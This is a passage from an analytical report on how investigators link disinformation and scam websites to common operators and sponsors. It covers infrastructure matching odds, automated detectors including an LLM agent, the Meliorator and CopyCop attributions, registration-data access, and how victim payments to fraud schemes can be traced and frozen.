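She multiplies the prior odds by each ratio in turn. If few others use the server, the product of the ratios is 7 × 50 × 500, or 175,000, which turns odds of 1 to 10,000 into 17.5 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If the server is a crowded shared host, the product is 1,750 and the odds become 0.175 to 1, a probability of about 15%. A report that listed only "same registrar, same day, same server" would look identical in both cases.

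The prior odds matter just as much. If only one site per million in the pool were a sister site, a match on even the little-used server would give her just a 15% chance of having found one. An automated search through a huge database will produce more coincidences than a check of a few dozen suspicious sites, so it needs stronger matches.

A missing match can mean very little. In this example, 90% of the sister sites don't show the *Courier*'s server address, because a content delivery network hides it. Finding a different address therefore lowers the odds that a site is a sister site by only about a tenth. Different wallet addresses can be just as uninformative. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams sent by message, describes a scammer who gave a different cryptocurrency address for each request and said each was valid for 30 minutes. Two victims who paid different addresses may well have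 paid the same person.

Real figures for such a table are hard to find, but DFRLab's check of image file names in Armenia comes close. It found the pattern on all eighteen sites in the group and on none of the 43 outside outlets. The pattern could still occur on as many as about 7% of unrelated sites, so the counts alone suggest that it is at least roughly 14 times as common in the group. The real ratio is probably far higher because the pattern is so unusual. But the pattern also helped to define the group, so its presence on all eighteen sites is weaker evidence than it seems.

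### Matches with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios works only if the matches are independent, meaning that unrelated sites which share one trait are no more likely to share the next. Suppose the *Gazette*'s server belongs to a reseller, a small firm that buys domains and hosting in bulk and sells them as a package. The reseller chose the same registrar for nearly all its customers, so the registrar adds nothing once the investigator has counted the server, and its ratio falls from 7 to 1. If the reseller also registers its orders in batches, a fifth of its unrelated customers might share the *Courier*'s registration day, and that ratio would fall from 50 to 2.5. With both changes, the product is 1,250 and the probability drops from 95% to about 11%.

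To avoid this mistake, she has to compare sister sites with unrelated sites that already share the traits she has counted. In practice, that means finding out who else uses the server and how they came to use it.

Website-building kits cause the same problem. A kit may supply the theme, plugins, page structure and visitor-counting service, so four matches can come from one download. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (2025) finds that smaller groups of fake shops tended to use a visitor-counting service called 51.la, and suggests that these groups may share tools and manuals. Two fake shops that both use 51.la could therefore have different operators who followed the same instructions. A shared 51.la account number would be much stronger evidence, but searching by account number would miss many links between shops, since one large group had 2,291 account numbers.

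### How common the traits are

*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined scam texts that people in the UK had reported to their phone companies. One registrar, NameSilo, accounted for 26.3% of the scam links. About a quarter of the unrelated scam sites in these texts will therefore match a NameSilo-registered site by chance. Even if an operator uses only NameSilo, a match is at most 1 ÷ 0.263, or about 3.8, times as likely when that operator runs both sites as when the sites are unrelated.

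How strongly a trait appears to indicate phishing can depend on the comparison group. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) found no certificate for 64.6% of Danish domains used for phishing and 11.9% of popular domains, a ratio of 5.4. It also found none for 57.4% of little-visited domains, so the ratio against that group is only 1.1. The study's search service may have missed some certificates. The other traits showed much the same pattern, and none reliably identified phishing on its own.

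These ratios concern whether a site is used for phishing, not whether two sites have the same operator, but one of the underlying frequencies helps with both questions. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, supplied 87.6% of the certificates on the little-visited sites, so if two obscure sites both use it, the ratio for a shared operator is at most 1.14. Newly built sites for fake newspapers and investment firms are also obscure, so comparing them with famous sites will make ordinary traits look suspicious.

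The most informative measurements for shared servers come from an older paper, *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (Khalil, Guan and colleagues, 2017), which looked for malicious domains through their connections to known ones. When the software treated every shared server address as a connection, it caught 99% of the malicious domains but also flagged 49% of the harmless ones. A flag therefore only about doubled the odds that a domain was malicious.

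They then trained a program to separate dedicated addresses, which host one customer's domains, from public addresses, which host unrelated customers, based on how many domains an address and its neighbors host. Under their new rule, two domains are connected if they share a dedicated address, or several public addresses on different networks. With these connections, the same software still caught more than 99% of the malicious domains and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 100 or more. The results are this good partly because the rule leaves out domains that have no such connection.

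Khalil and colleagues also explain how an earlier rule could wrongly link unrelated sites. The rule connected any two domains that had shared IP addresses on more than one network, on the theory that unrelated domains would rarely do so. But Amazon's hosting service spans two networks, so two unrelated Amazon customers could meet the condition. The earlier rule produced about twice as many false alarms as the new one (1.33% against 0.63%), which Khalil and colleagues attribute mainly to public hosting of this kind.

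Treating every cloud address as public can mean missing real connections between domains. A standard lookup tool classed one Amazon address as public, but it hosted only five domains, all belonging to Spooner Inc. and its subsidiaries. Khalil and colleagues also tested whether dedicated addresses that are close together indicate a connection. False alarms rose to 2.36%, and the software caught only 93% of malicious domains. This is a good reason to give little weight to the nearby addresses that VIGINUM reported for CopyCop.

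Bulletproof hosts can also be crowded. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) counted 1,159 domains at one such company, 372 of them on a single address. Two sites on that address may have had nothing else in common.

### Hounsel's test of automatic detection

If deceptive sites tend to have similar registration and hosting, software might recognize new ones without starting from a known site. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this idea in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*. They collected 551 disinformation sites, 553 genuine news sites and 555 non-news sites, then trained a model to sort them into these three classes using 33 features of each site's domain, certificate and hosting.

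Such a model gives each site a score, and its users choose the score above which they flag a site. A lower threshold catches more disinformation sites but also wrongly flags more other sites. An ROC curve plots the share of disinformation sites caught against the share of other sites wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen disinformation site scores higher than a randomly chosen other site, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hounsel and colleagues measured an area of 0.95 for disinformation sites.

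The most useful feature was a news-like word in the domain, such as "herald" or "tribune." Certificates contributed little, and a feature based on Google Analytics account numbers didn't improve accuracy. An account number is useful in a pivot search because it can connect a new site to one known operator, but a general detector needs traits that many operators share.

Hounsel and colleagues then ran the model for five days on 1,326,151 live sites, which they found through new domains, new certificates, Twitter and Reddit. To check the results, they labeled 300 sites that had appeared on Twitter, 100 from each class the model had assigned. About one in twenty of the sites flagged as disinformation really was a disinformation site, a precision of 0.05.

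The main reason is probably the base rate, the share of all the sites checked that are disinformation. It was a third in the first test and is tiny on the live web. If the model caught 90% of disinformation sites and wrongly flagged 5% of the others (invented figures), it would flag about 496 disinformation sites and 55 others in the first test, for a precision of 90%. Among 100,000 live sites, 300 of them disinformation, it would flag 270 disinformation sites and 4,985 others, for a precision of 5%. The area under the ROC curve would be the same in both cases, because it does not depend on how common disinformation is.

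Base rates alone could therefore explain the fall, but Hounsel and colleagues suspect two further causes. The training data was ageing, and current disinformation sites may be built differently. The model may also have learned a quirk of the dataset. Every genuine news site in it was still online, but only about 34% of the disinformation sites were, and the researchers reconstructed the rest from archives. An expired certificate, the tenth most useful feature, may partly have indicated that a site was abandoned rather than deceptive. The researchers did not test how much each cause contributed.

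They still considered a precision of 0.05 usable if people review the flagged sites, because reviewers could quickly discard the false alarms. Their small trial found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. Many of the features are also available before a site publishes anything. The argument is convincing for a short list of suspects, since checking twenty sites to find one is not much work. It is weaker for a live stream of all sites. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of 1.3 million sites, reviewers would face about 66,000 false alarms, or some 1,100 hours of work at a minute each.

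The useful traits can also differ by country. Server location didn't help Hounsel and colleagues, because most sites in all three classes were hosted in the United States. *Finding Fake News Websites in the Wild* (2024) describes a Brazilian study in which fake news sites were more likely than credible ones to use foreign hosting, a difference that a model trained on American sites would have missed.

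A newer approach uses connections between sites instead of their hosting. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) mapped which news domains people shared in the same Telegram chats. Unreliable domains tended to appear together, and adding this network data to a model improved its accuracy by 13–14%. But the best accuracy was 0.63 with the sites' content and 0.53 without it, which is far too low to justify accusing any one site.

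### ScamFerret and other scam detectors

*ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) replaced the fixed set of features with an AI agent, a language model that chooses what to look up. Its prompt lists nine typical signs of a scam, such as unusually low prices and nonexistent companies. The agent has nine tools, which let it read a site's pages, search the web and social media, and retrieve registration data, DNS records and certificates. After each result, it decides whether it needs more information, up to a limit of ten steps, and then gives a verdict with reasons.

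ScamFerret, using GPT-4, reached an accuracy of 0.972 on four types of English-language scam site and 0.993 on fake shops in English, German and Japanese. It retrieved registration data for 99.5% of sites. Its reasons included the domain in 78% of cases, user reviews in 64% and certificates in 32%. The experiments date from April 2024, and newer models may well do better.

The test set does not reflect real base rates, since it contained 1,200 scam sites and 1,200 legitimate ones. Nakano and colleagues did make the test harder by removing the most popular domains, which are easy to recognize as legitimate. For a more realistic base rate, Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAMMAGNIFIER*, identified 46,746 fraudulent sites among 1,155,237 shopping domains, or about 4%. ScamFerret's precision at this and other base rates follows from its published error rates:

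| Share of scams among the sites checked | Precision, four English scam types | Precision, fake shops in three languages |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 98% | 99.7% |
| 4% | 67% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 25% |

The figures for fake shops are fragile because they depend on two false alarms among 600 legitimate shops. With six false alarms, precision at the 4% base rate would be about 80%.

Some of ScamFerret's mistakes had a common cause. Of the 33 scam sites it missed, 14 were subdomains of a single domain that was about to be deleted. It also wrongly flagged some sites whose owners used a privacy service in their registration data, which it treated as suspicious although many honest owners do the same.

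The agent took about 73 seconds to check each site, at a cost of 21 cents. At that price, checking all the sites in Hounsel's five-day trial would have cost about $275,000. Prices have fallen since, but running a cheap filter first and sending only the flagged sites to an agent would still make sense. The filter would raise the base rate among the sites sent to the agent, so the agent's verdicts would be more reliable. The improvement would be smaller than the table implies if the filter and the agent relied on the same warning signs, such as a recent registration date, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

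Language models may also need special training for this work. In *ScamNet* (2025), another team led by Bitaab found that existing language models were worse than older machine-learning systems at recognizing fraudulent shops. Training a model further for the task raised its detection rate from 22% to 96%. ScamFerret did well without such training, possibly because it could look up outside information. However, the two teams tested on different websites, so their results aren't directly comparable.

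A larger live trial shows how hard it is to check such results. In *LOKI*, Paudel and Stringhini (2025) developed a way to choose search terms that tend to return scam sites. They passed the results to a detector that uses 103 features of registration, DNS, page content and reputation, and that had a precision of 0.983 in testing. In the live trial, it flagged 52,493 of 271,161 sites, and Paudel and Stringhini describe every flagged site as a newly discovered scam.

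Ratings from ScamAdviser, a service that scores websites for trustworthiness, only partly support the detector's results. About 62% of the flagged sites scored below the minimum that earlier researchers had required for a legitimate site. Paudel and Stringhini argue that such ratings are slow to reflect new scams, which is plausible. But the detector may also have flagged honest businesses, because they trained and tested it on legitimate businesses with good rankings on Trustpilot, a review site, and obscure honest businesses probably look more like scams than those do. The number of real scams among the 52,493 flagged sites is unknown.

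Correctly identifying two sites as scams does not show that they have the same operator. *Characterizing Event-themed Malicious Web Campaigns* (2025) used software to sort war-themed websites into three groups by similarity. The researchers checked 50 sites in the most suspicious group by hand and judged 38 suspicious, including 11 scams. The sites in that group were similar in kind but might have had dozens of separate owners. ScamFerret evaluates each site separately, and Nakano and colleagues suggest adding tools that compare sites to find those run by the same attacker.

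## From a group of websites to a named person or sponsor

The investigator now knows that whoever runs the *Wexmouth Courier* also runs eleven other sites, but she doesn't know who that is. Servers, certificates and tracking codes identify machines and accounts, but not the people who use them. To learn a name, she needs a record of somebody signing up, logging in or paying.

Suppose the police take over and obtain the hosting company's customer file. The name in it is invented, but the login address in the file belongs to an office building and the card number to the marketing agency's bookkeeper, so the police have probably found the operator. To reach the construction firm, they would need the agency's contracts and bank statements, which would require another legal order and the cooperation of the agency's country.

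### Who can see registration data

Until 2018, anyone could usually look up a domain buyer's name, street address, email and phone number for free. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on May 25 of that year. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names and sets rules for registrars, responded by letting registrars withhold buyers' personal details from the public. Many registrars withheld them for all customers, including companies and people outside the EU, which was simpler than sorting customers by type.

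The purchase date and the registrar's name stayed public. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2026), an agent used public records to date the registration of a suspected fraud site's domain to around March 25, 2026. Some companies sell archives of registration data from before 2018, but these don't help with a domain as new as the *Courier*'s.

ICANN's free Registration Data Request Service forwards an investigator's request to the registrar. It opened in November 2023 as a two-year pilot and is still running. Registrars join voluntarily and decide each request themselves, weighing the reason given against the buyer's privacy. During the pilot, they disclosed data in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the requests they closed. That rate is a poor guide to how often police with a court order get data, because many requests came from trademark owners and others who could not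 legally compel an answer. The rate also excludes registrars that never joined.

Article 28 of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, requires registrars, and the registries that manage endings such as .fr, to keep accurate records of each buyer's name, email address and phone number. They must publish whatever is not personal data, such as a company's name. When a "legitimate access seeker" makes a lawful and justified request, the registrar or registry must reply within 72 hours, although the reply can be a refusal. The directive's preamble gives police and cyber-incident teams as examples. Journalists and academics have to find a basis for their request in EU or national law, so it is much less certain that they qualify.

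A directive works through national laws, and EU countries had until October 17, 2024 to put theirs in place. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 countries because they had not fully done so. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. The rules therefore apply unevenly in 2026, and an investigator's chances depend partly on which country's law covers the registrar.

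Even a verified record may name the wrong person. Under the preamble, registrars should verify at least one way of contacting the buyer, but a throwaway email address passes if somebody answers the message. If a registrar demands a passport, the buyer can send a scan of a stolen one or recruit a stranger to supply their own.

Company registers have the same weakness, because the person listed may not be the one running the company. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) investigated the suppliers of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of real newspapers. For one supplier, TNSecurity, the British companies register named an 18-year-old Latvian. The reporters found that she may actually come from Pskov in Russia, and they could not establish whether she controlled the firm. Young people from Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had registered around a dozen British companies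 within a few months, often at the same address.

A false name can still help an investigator who has the rest of the registrar's records on the buyer. The buyer has to receive the registrar's emails, pay the bill and log in from somewhere, and faking all of these for years is hard.

### Legal orders, mistakes and leaks

American prosecutors can obtain a customer's name, login addresses and means of payment from an email or hosting company with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval. They need a search warrant to read the customer's emails. Companies delete old logs, so investigators often begin by asking them to preserve an account's data, which US law requires them to do for 90 days at a time.

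Requests for data from companies abroad traditionally go through the other country's authorities and can take months. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which applies from August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider in another, with a deadline of ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It covers registrars, privacy services, email providers and hosting companies. Neither route is much use against a bulletproof host in a country that won't enforce the order.

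Email accounts often reveal more than domain records. An email provider may hold a phone number, the IP address used to create the account, and a recovery email address for resetting a lost password. People tend to choose a recovery address they can access, which may be an old personal account opened before they had a reason to hide their identity. Payment records can identify both the operator and whoever funds the work, unless the payer also used a front person.

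Legal orders can identify a sponsor only if a company that complies with them has records of the sponsor's dealings. A military intelligence officer in Moscow and a contractor who banks there can easily avoid leaving such records. In these cases, the public evidence comes mostly from leaks and from material that intelligence services choose to release. Either can contain the instruction or payment record that an investigator needs, but outsiders usually can't tell how the source obtained it or what the source left out.

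### Meliorator

In July 2024 the US, Dutch and Canadian governments exposed Meliorator, a program that created and ran fake accounts on X. After a user chose a type of persona, the program filled in a biography, location and political views, then registered the account. Many of the accounts had AI-generated profile pictures, and one had 23 followers. They posed as Americans, among others, and posted videos of President Putin justifying the war in Ukraine.

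The FBI's investigation of a Russian bot farm began with the sponsor, which most investigators reach last, if at all. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, which describes the FBI's affidavit, an unnamed US government agency told the FBI that executives at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had set up the bot farm. The agency identified two RT employees, one who had the idea and one who carried it out. It also said that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later recruited both into a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval.

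The FBI then sought company records to confirm the tip. X supplied the email addresses behind the suspect accounts, and many used two obscure domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com. The registrar, Namecheap, is based in Arizona, so it had to obey an American court. Its records listed a customer who didn't exist and showed a login through a VPN server in Lithuania, which hid the user's location.

The file led to a Google account that was associated with the domains and had been set up from a Russian network address. That account listed a second account as its recovery address, and the second listed a third. The third account was created in December 2015, years before the bot farm, and its phone number belonged to one of the two RT employees in the tip. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* describes this employee as Meliorator's lead developer.

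The tip makes this match more convincing because the FBI already had two names, and the records led to one of them. However, the match is weaker confirmation if the other agency identified the developer from the same phone number or email accounts. The public can't rule that out, because the government hasn't said which agency it was or how it identified the developer.

The records also do no more than connect the domains to a developer at RT. The claims that an FSB officer led the organization and that the Kremlin approved it come from the tip, and nothing published from X, Namecheap or Google addresses them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* adds that the Kremlin gave financial support, but includes no evidence of a payment. It names RT, the FSB and the Presidential Administration, but identifies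 the people only as "Individual A," "Individual B" and "FSB Officer 1."

Payments played a less visible part in the identification. WORLD's *Russia using bots to spread misinformation on social media, DOJ says* reports that the FBI sifted through bitcoin payments along with the false email accounts and disguised addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice mentions payments only as a legal ground, arguing that the FSB's use of American domains broke sanctions law and that paying for them broke money laundering law. The department used money laundering law again against Doppelganger, according to its *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government Sponsored Foreign Malign*, which announced the seizure of 32 domains.

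The government seized the two domains under court warrants that ordered Namecheap to redirect them to FBI servers. It searched 968 X accounts but, contrary to some headlines, did not seize them. X had already suspended many of the bots, and it voluntarily suspended the rest.

Meliorator needed the domains to receive the verification codes that X emailed to each account. The mail arrived on Meliorator's own server, where the program read the code and entered it. An FBI official expected the loss of the domains to have "a significant impact" on the operation, which is plausible for the existing accounts. But a developer could buy another domain for a few dollars and point the same program at it.

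### What outsiders can check about Meliorator

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint advisory with the Dutch and Canadian agencies, lists the domains' server addresses, certificates and mail servers, with dates. Both domains pointed to the same server from July to December 2023, then appeared on the same new server, one on January 9, 2024 and the other on January 12. Anyone with access to passive DNS can look this up. These technical records are good evidence that one operator ran both domains, but nothing in them links the domains to RT.

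The first domain in the list appeared on April 21, 2022. On April 22, 2023, it moved from its server to a different address, then returned five days later. The timing would fit a one-year registration that expired and was renewed late. If so, Namecheap would have had a second payment to examine.

The list also dates one mail server's last use two and a half years before its first, which must be a typing error. It includes addresses and mail services that belong to legitimate companies, and the agencies advise readers to investigate an address before blocking it.

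The program gave each bot an internet address to match its supposed location, so that "Minneapolis" accounts did not appear to come from Russia. But it left another trace that only X could see, because it made every bot send X an identical description of its browser. Many real people use identical browsers, so this would be weak evidence by itself. Combined with email addresses on the same two domains, it could help X find accounts that the FBI had missed.

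### Who paid for CopyCop

The server and registration records described earlier tie CopyCop's first fake newspapers to John Mark Dougan, but they don't show who paid him. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was funding him. Its reporters had seen more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained, mostly dating from March 2021 to August 2024.

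According to the documents, an officer using the name Yury Khoroshevsky paid money directly into Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022. He used the same name as deputy director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute founded by the nationalist writer Alexander Dugin. The center's head, Valery Korovin, was Dougan's main contact. In 2024, when some of the fake news sites had trouble using Western AI services, Dougan asked Korovin for money to build a server that could generate articles itself. Some of the GRU payments came after these difficulties. Dougan also boasted to Korovin about the false Cartier story.

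The documents contain evidence that website records can't supply, covering payments, instructions and a working relationship over several years. But the *Post* doesn't say whether they include bank records or only messages that mention payments. Two anonymous European officials gave the officer's real surname, Khoroshenky, and placed him in the GRU's Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political interference. The intelligence service also chose which documents to share, and it wanted to show the extent of Russian interference.

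Dougan told the *Post* that he was not behind sites such as *DC Weekly*, did not know Korovin or Khoroshenky, and had no connection with the Russian government. "No one sends me money for anything," he said. He later said that he worked as an IT consultant for an American company and that somebody must have fabricated the documents. Korovin called the claims a collection of accidental fragments, and Dugin denied any affiliation with the GRU. Dougan's denial about *DC Weekly* is hard to reconcile with the certificate and author name that the site shared with his security firm. His denial about the money is harder to test because the only published evidence is a newspaper's description of the documents.

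A forger could have read about the Cartier story in the press, so its appearance in the documents does little to authenticate them. The new server is a better test because outsiders should have noticed its effects. A researcher at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, did see more sites appear after the server started, which supports the documents. She also reported that the network's audience rose from 37.7 million views in May 2024 to 64 million by October, but these figures add very little support. If they are running totals since September 2023, as the article suggests, the network was gaining around 5 million views a month both before and after May.

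On December 31, 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury made a similar accusation in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, which announced sanctions on Korovin and his institute. The Treasury said the GRU had paid for an AI server, at least 100 fake news websites and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The rent claim is so specific that it was presumably based on a message or payment record, but the Treasury published neither.

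The formal notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, identifies Korovin by his date of birth, tax number and business registration. These details help banks distinguish him from other people with the same name, but they are not evidence that he took the GRU's money.

Without naming Dougan, the Treasury said the money went to the institute and to "U.S.-based facilitators." Gnida Project, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, says this phrase almost certainly refers to him. The server and the websites fit him, but "U.S.-based" does not, because he had lived in Moscow for years. The Treasury may have meant other people, or may have counted him among the institute's staff. The EU named him when it sanctioned him in December 2025.

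French findings are more cautious about the GRU. VIGINUM obtained additional information on Khoroshenky, but its summary calls him only a "potential" officer of Unit 29155. In that summary, VIGINUM notes that others have publicly accused him of financing and coordinating Storm-1516, without making the accusation itself. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued the same day as VIGINUM's report, blamed Russian actors for 77 campaigns since 2023.

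The *Post*, the Treasury and VIGINUM may all depend on the same documents. A European service that showed its files to a newspaper could also have shown them to the US government, and VIGINUM wrote after both accusations were public. Their agreement is still some evidence, because the Treasury's analysts presumably had ways of checking that a newspaper lacks.

A more recent leak suggests that the GRU was not the only Russian body involved. It comes from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelganger, and includes screenshots of chats that Gnida Project attributes to Sofiya Zakharova, an official in Russia's Presidential Administration. In one chat, she and someone codenamed "Edward Bernays" shared reports on two false stories about the leaders of Armenia and Ukraine. Gnida Project had already attributed both stories to Storm-1516 and is certain that the operation's own team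 wrote the reports. It thinks "Bernays" is connected to the GRU, mainly because he and Zakharova also discussed the kind of sabotage in Western countries that others have attributed to the GRU.

The chats are good evidence that the Presidential Administration at least coordinated with Storm-1516. They don't show who paid for it, and Gnida Project says the GRU's exact role remains unclear. The project has also found no clear evidence that Dougan has run the websites since 2025, although it recognized his voice in one campaign's narration. The payments the *Post* described therefore can't establish who has funded the newer sites.

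| Claim | Evidence behind it | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| One operator ran both Meliorator domains | Server and certificate history | Most of it |
| An RT employee developed Meliorator | Records from X, Namecheap and Google | The FBI's sworn description, but not the records |
| An FSB officer led the organization, with Kremlin approval | Tip from an unnamed US agency | Nothing beyond the accusation |
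| Dougan was behind CopyCop's early sites | Registration, server and certificate records | Much of it |
| A GRU officer paid Dougan | Documents from a European intelligence service | The *Post*'s description |
| The GRU paid for the server, websites and rent | Undisclosed US government evidence | Nothing beyond the accusation |
| The Presidential Administration coordinated with Storm-1516 | Leaked chats and reports | Published screenshots, and whether the campaigns took place |

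The FBI's description of its records carries more weight than an ordinary press statement, since an agent swore to it before a judge. But a judge who approves a warrant hears only the government's side and decides whether there is probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. The Treasury can impose sanctions without a judge's approval. The people it names can challenge the decision afterward, but a Russian official with no assets in the United States has little reason to try.

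### The EU exposure matrix

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, published an "exposure matrix" in March 2025 for describing how closely a website or account is tied to a state. It has four grades:

- **Official state channels** openly belong to a government, such as a ministry's website or an embassy's account.
- **State-controlled channels** are outlets that a state openly owns or directs, such as RT.
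- **State-linked channels** hide their connection to a state, but investigators have evidence of one.
- **State-aligned channels** repeatedly support a state's operations and may share technical or behavioral traits with them, but the evidence isn't strong enough to establish a connection.

An investigator can usually place a channel in one of the top two grades by reading a company register or the outlet's own website. The other two grades require the kinds of evidence used against Meliorator and CopyCop. Technical links alone would have justified calling the early CopyCop sites state-aligned. The sites matched one another and pushed Russian stories, and the man apparently running them lived in Moscow, but he could have been working for himself. The evidence of GRU payments would make the same sites state-linked.

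The matrix lets an analyst report a suspicious channel without overstating the case. Its lowest grade, "state-aligned", is also the riskiest, because a sincere supporter of Russia who shares the same stories every day may look much like a hidden contractor, and a government's use of the label could damage that person's reputation. The grades also don't identify a sponsor. A state-linked site could belong to the GRU, the Presidential Administration or a businessman hoping to impress either, so the analyst still has to name the body and state how confident they are.

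### Who does this work in 2026

The US government closed or cut most of its specialized units for foreign influence within a few months:

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024, when Congress did not renew its authority. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that replaced it in April 2025.
- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025 and narrowed the use of criminal charges against undeclared foreign agents.
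- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect elections, put staff who had worked on disinformation on leave that same month.
- Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that her office would wind down its Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its remaining functions elsewhere.

Officials in the new administration argued that these units had encouraged censorship of Americans or duplicated work done elsewhere. Former staff and many researchers replied that the units mostly tracked foreign governments and warned those governments' targets.

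The FBI can still obtain a registrar's file, as its 2026 fraud case shows, and the Treasury can still impose sanctions. The larger loss is probably at the earlier stage of finding leads, because fewer American officials now have that job. The exposure of Meliorator began at that stage, when one agency told another where to look.

More of the public work now comes from Europe. The Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* describes how VIGINUM detected a network it calls Rokh Solis in March 2026, ahead of France's municipal elections. Four websites shared technical features, and suspicious accounts promoted them on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook. The European External Action Service continues to publish on foreign operations.

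Technology companies and independent groups, including OpenAI, Recorded Future, DFRLab and Gnida Project, do much of the remaining tracing. A company can examine its own customers' accounts, but it can't order a bank or another company to hand over records. Independent groups depend on public traces, leaks and whatever companies choose to share. They could have found that Meliorator's two domains used the same servers, but they could not have made Google reveal the recovery addresses that led to the developer.

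## Following and blocking the money

Following payments exposes fraud more readily than influence work, because Norvale's victims know where they sent their money and have a reason to report it. The *Courier* has no such victims, and the construction firm could simply pay the agency's ordinary invoice for "regional advertising." Outsiders would probably learn of the payment only through a leak, as with the alleged GRU payments to Dougan.

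Losing a payment route also hurts a scam more than an influence operation. If a bank closes the agency's account, the construction firm can pay some other way next month, and the sites stay online in the meantime. If Norvale loses an account, it can't collect the deposits victims were about to make, and some of them may use the delay to ask a relative for advice.

### One victim's payments

Suppose a retired dentist sends Norvale 250 euros by card, then 18,000 euros by bank transfer and finally 40,000 euros in cryptocurrency.

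As McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*, a card payment has at least five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the merchant, and the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank. When the dentist types in her card number, the acquiring bank asks her bank to approve the payment, and the money follows about a day later. Her bank's record includes the amount, the acquiring bank's number and country, a code for the merchant's type of business, and a number that identifies the merchant's account.

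A careful bank won't open a merchant account for an invented investment firm, so Norvale can register a shell company that supposedly sells cosmetics, or pay a processor to pass its charges through somebody else's account. The name on the dentist's statement may then lead only to the processor. But the acquiring bank has a strong reason to investigate, because cardholders can dispute a payment months later and the bank must cover the refund if the merchant has disappeared. Banks commonly withhold 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a merchant whose account closes after a complaint can lose all the withheld money.

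The 18,000 euros go to a mule account, a bank account held by a recruit or under a fake identity. The adviser describes its holder as the firm's "settlement agent." Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds and warn customers when the payee's name doesn't match the account. The dentist sees no warning because the adviser gave her the name on the account.

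The receiving bank knows which identity document was used to open the account, which devices log in to it and where the money goes next. Whoever controls the account can forward the money within minutes to several other accounts or to a cryptocurrency exchange. The sending bank can hold a suspicious transfer before it leaves. After that, only the bank that has the money can freeze it, and that bank may soon be in another country.

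Reporting fraud quickly can help banks freeze the money. In 2023 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop payments worth $758 million in 3,008 cases, and banks froze 71% of the money. In these cases, somebody noticed the fraud in time. Norvale's dashboard shows the dentist's deposit growing, so she may not report anything for weeks. The history of the mule's account is still useful then, because transfers from other pensioners lead to other victims. The mule may have answered an online job advertisement and never met the operators.

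For the last payment, the adviser helps the dentist open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, which checks her passport. She buys USDT, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, here one US dollar). She sends it to an address, a string of letters and numbers that works like an account number. The blockchain, a public ledger of all transfers, records the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time, but no names.

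A victim's bank can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. Tether, the company that issues USDT, can freeze USDT at any address, but nobody can do the same with bitcoin. Scam operators can move the coins within minutes, so a freeze usually depends on someone having already identified their addresses.

Many scammers then pay a laundering service to exchange the coins for cash or for coins with a cleaner history. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of the more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency laundered in 2025. The money is easier to stop once it reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities. The exchange can freeze the account and identify its holder, who may be another mule.

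### The banks behind spam

The idea that payments are a weak point comes largely from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that was hardest to replace.

From August to October 2010, the researchers collected almost a billion links from spam emails and visited domains that accounted for 98% of them. They focused on shops selling pharmaceuticals, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to affiliate programs, which supply the shops and take the payments while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission. The researchers used similarities in the pages' content and code to sort 69,002 domains into 45 programs and shop brands.

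To find out where the money went, researchers tried to buy goods from the major spam-advertised programs, using a new prepaid Visa card for each order. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorized and 56 were completed. The card issuer's records showed only 13 acquiring banks. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and one of those three, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%.

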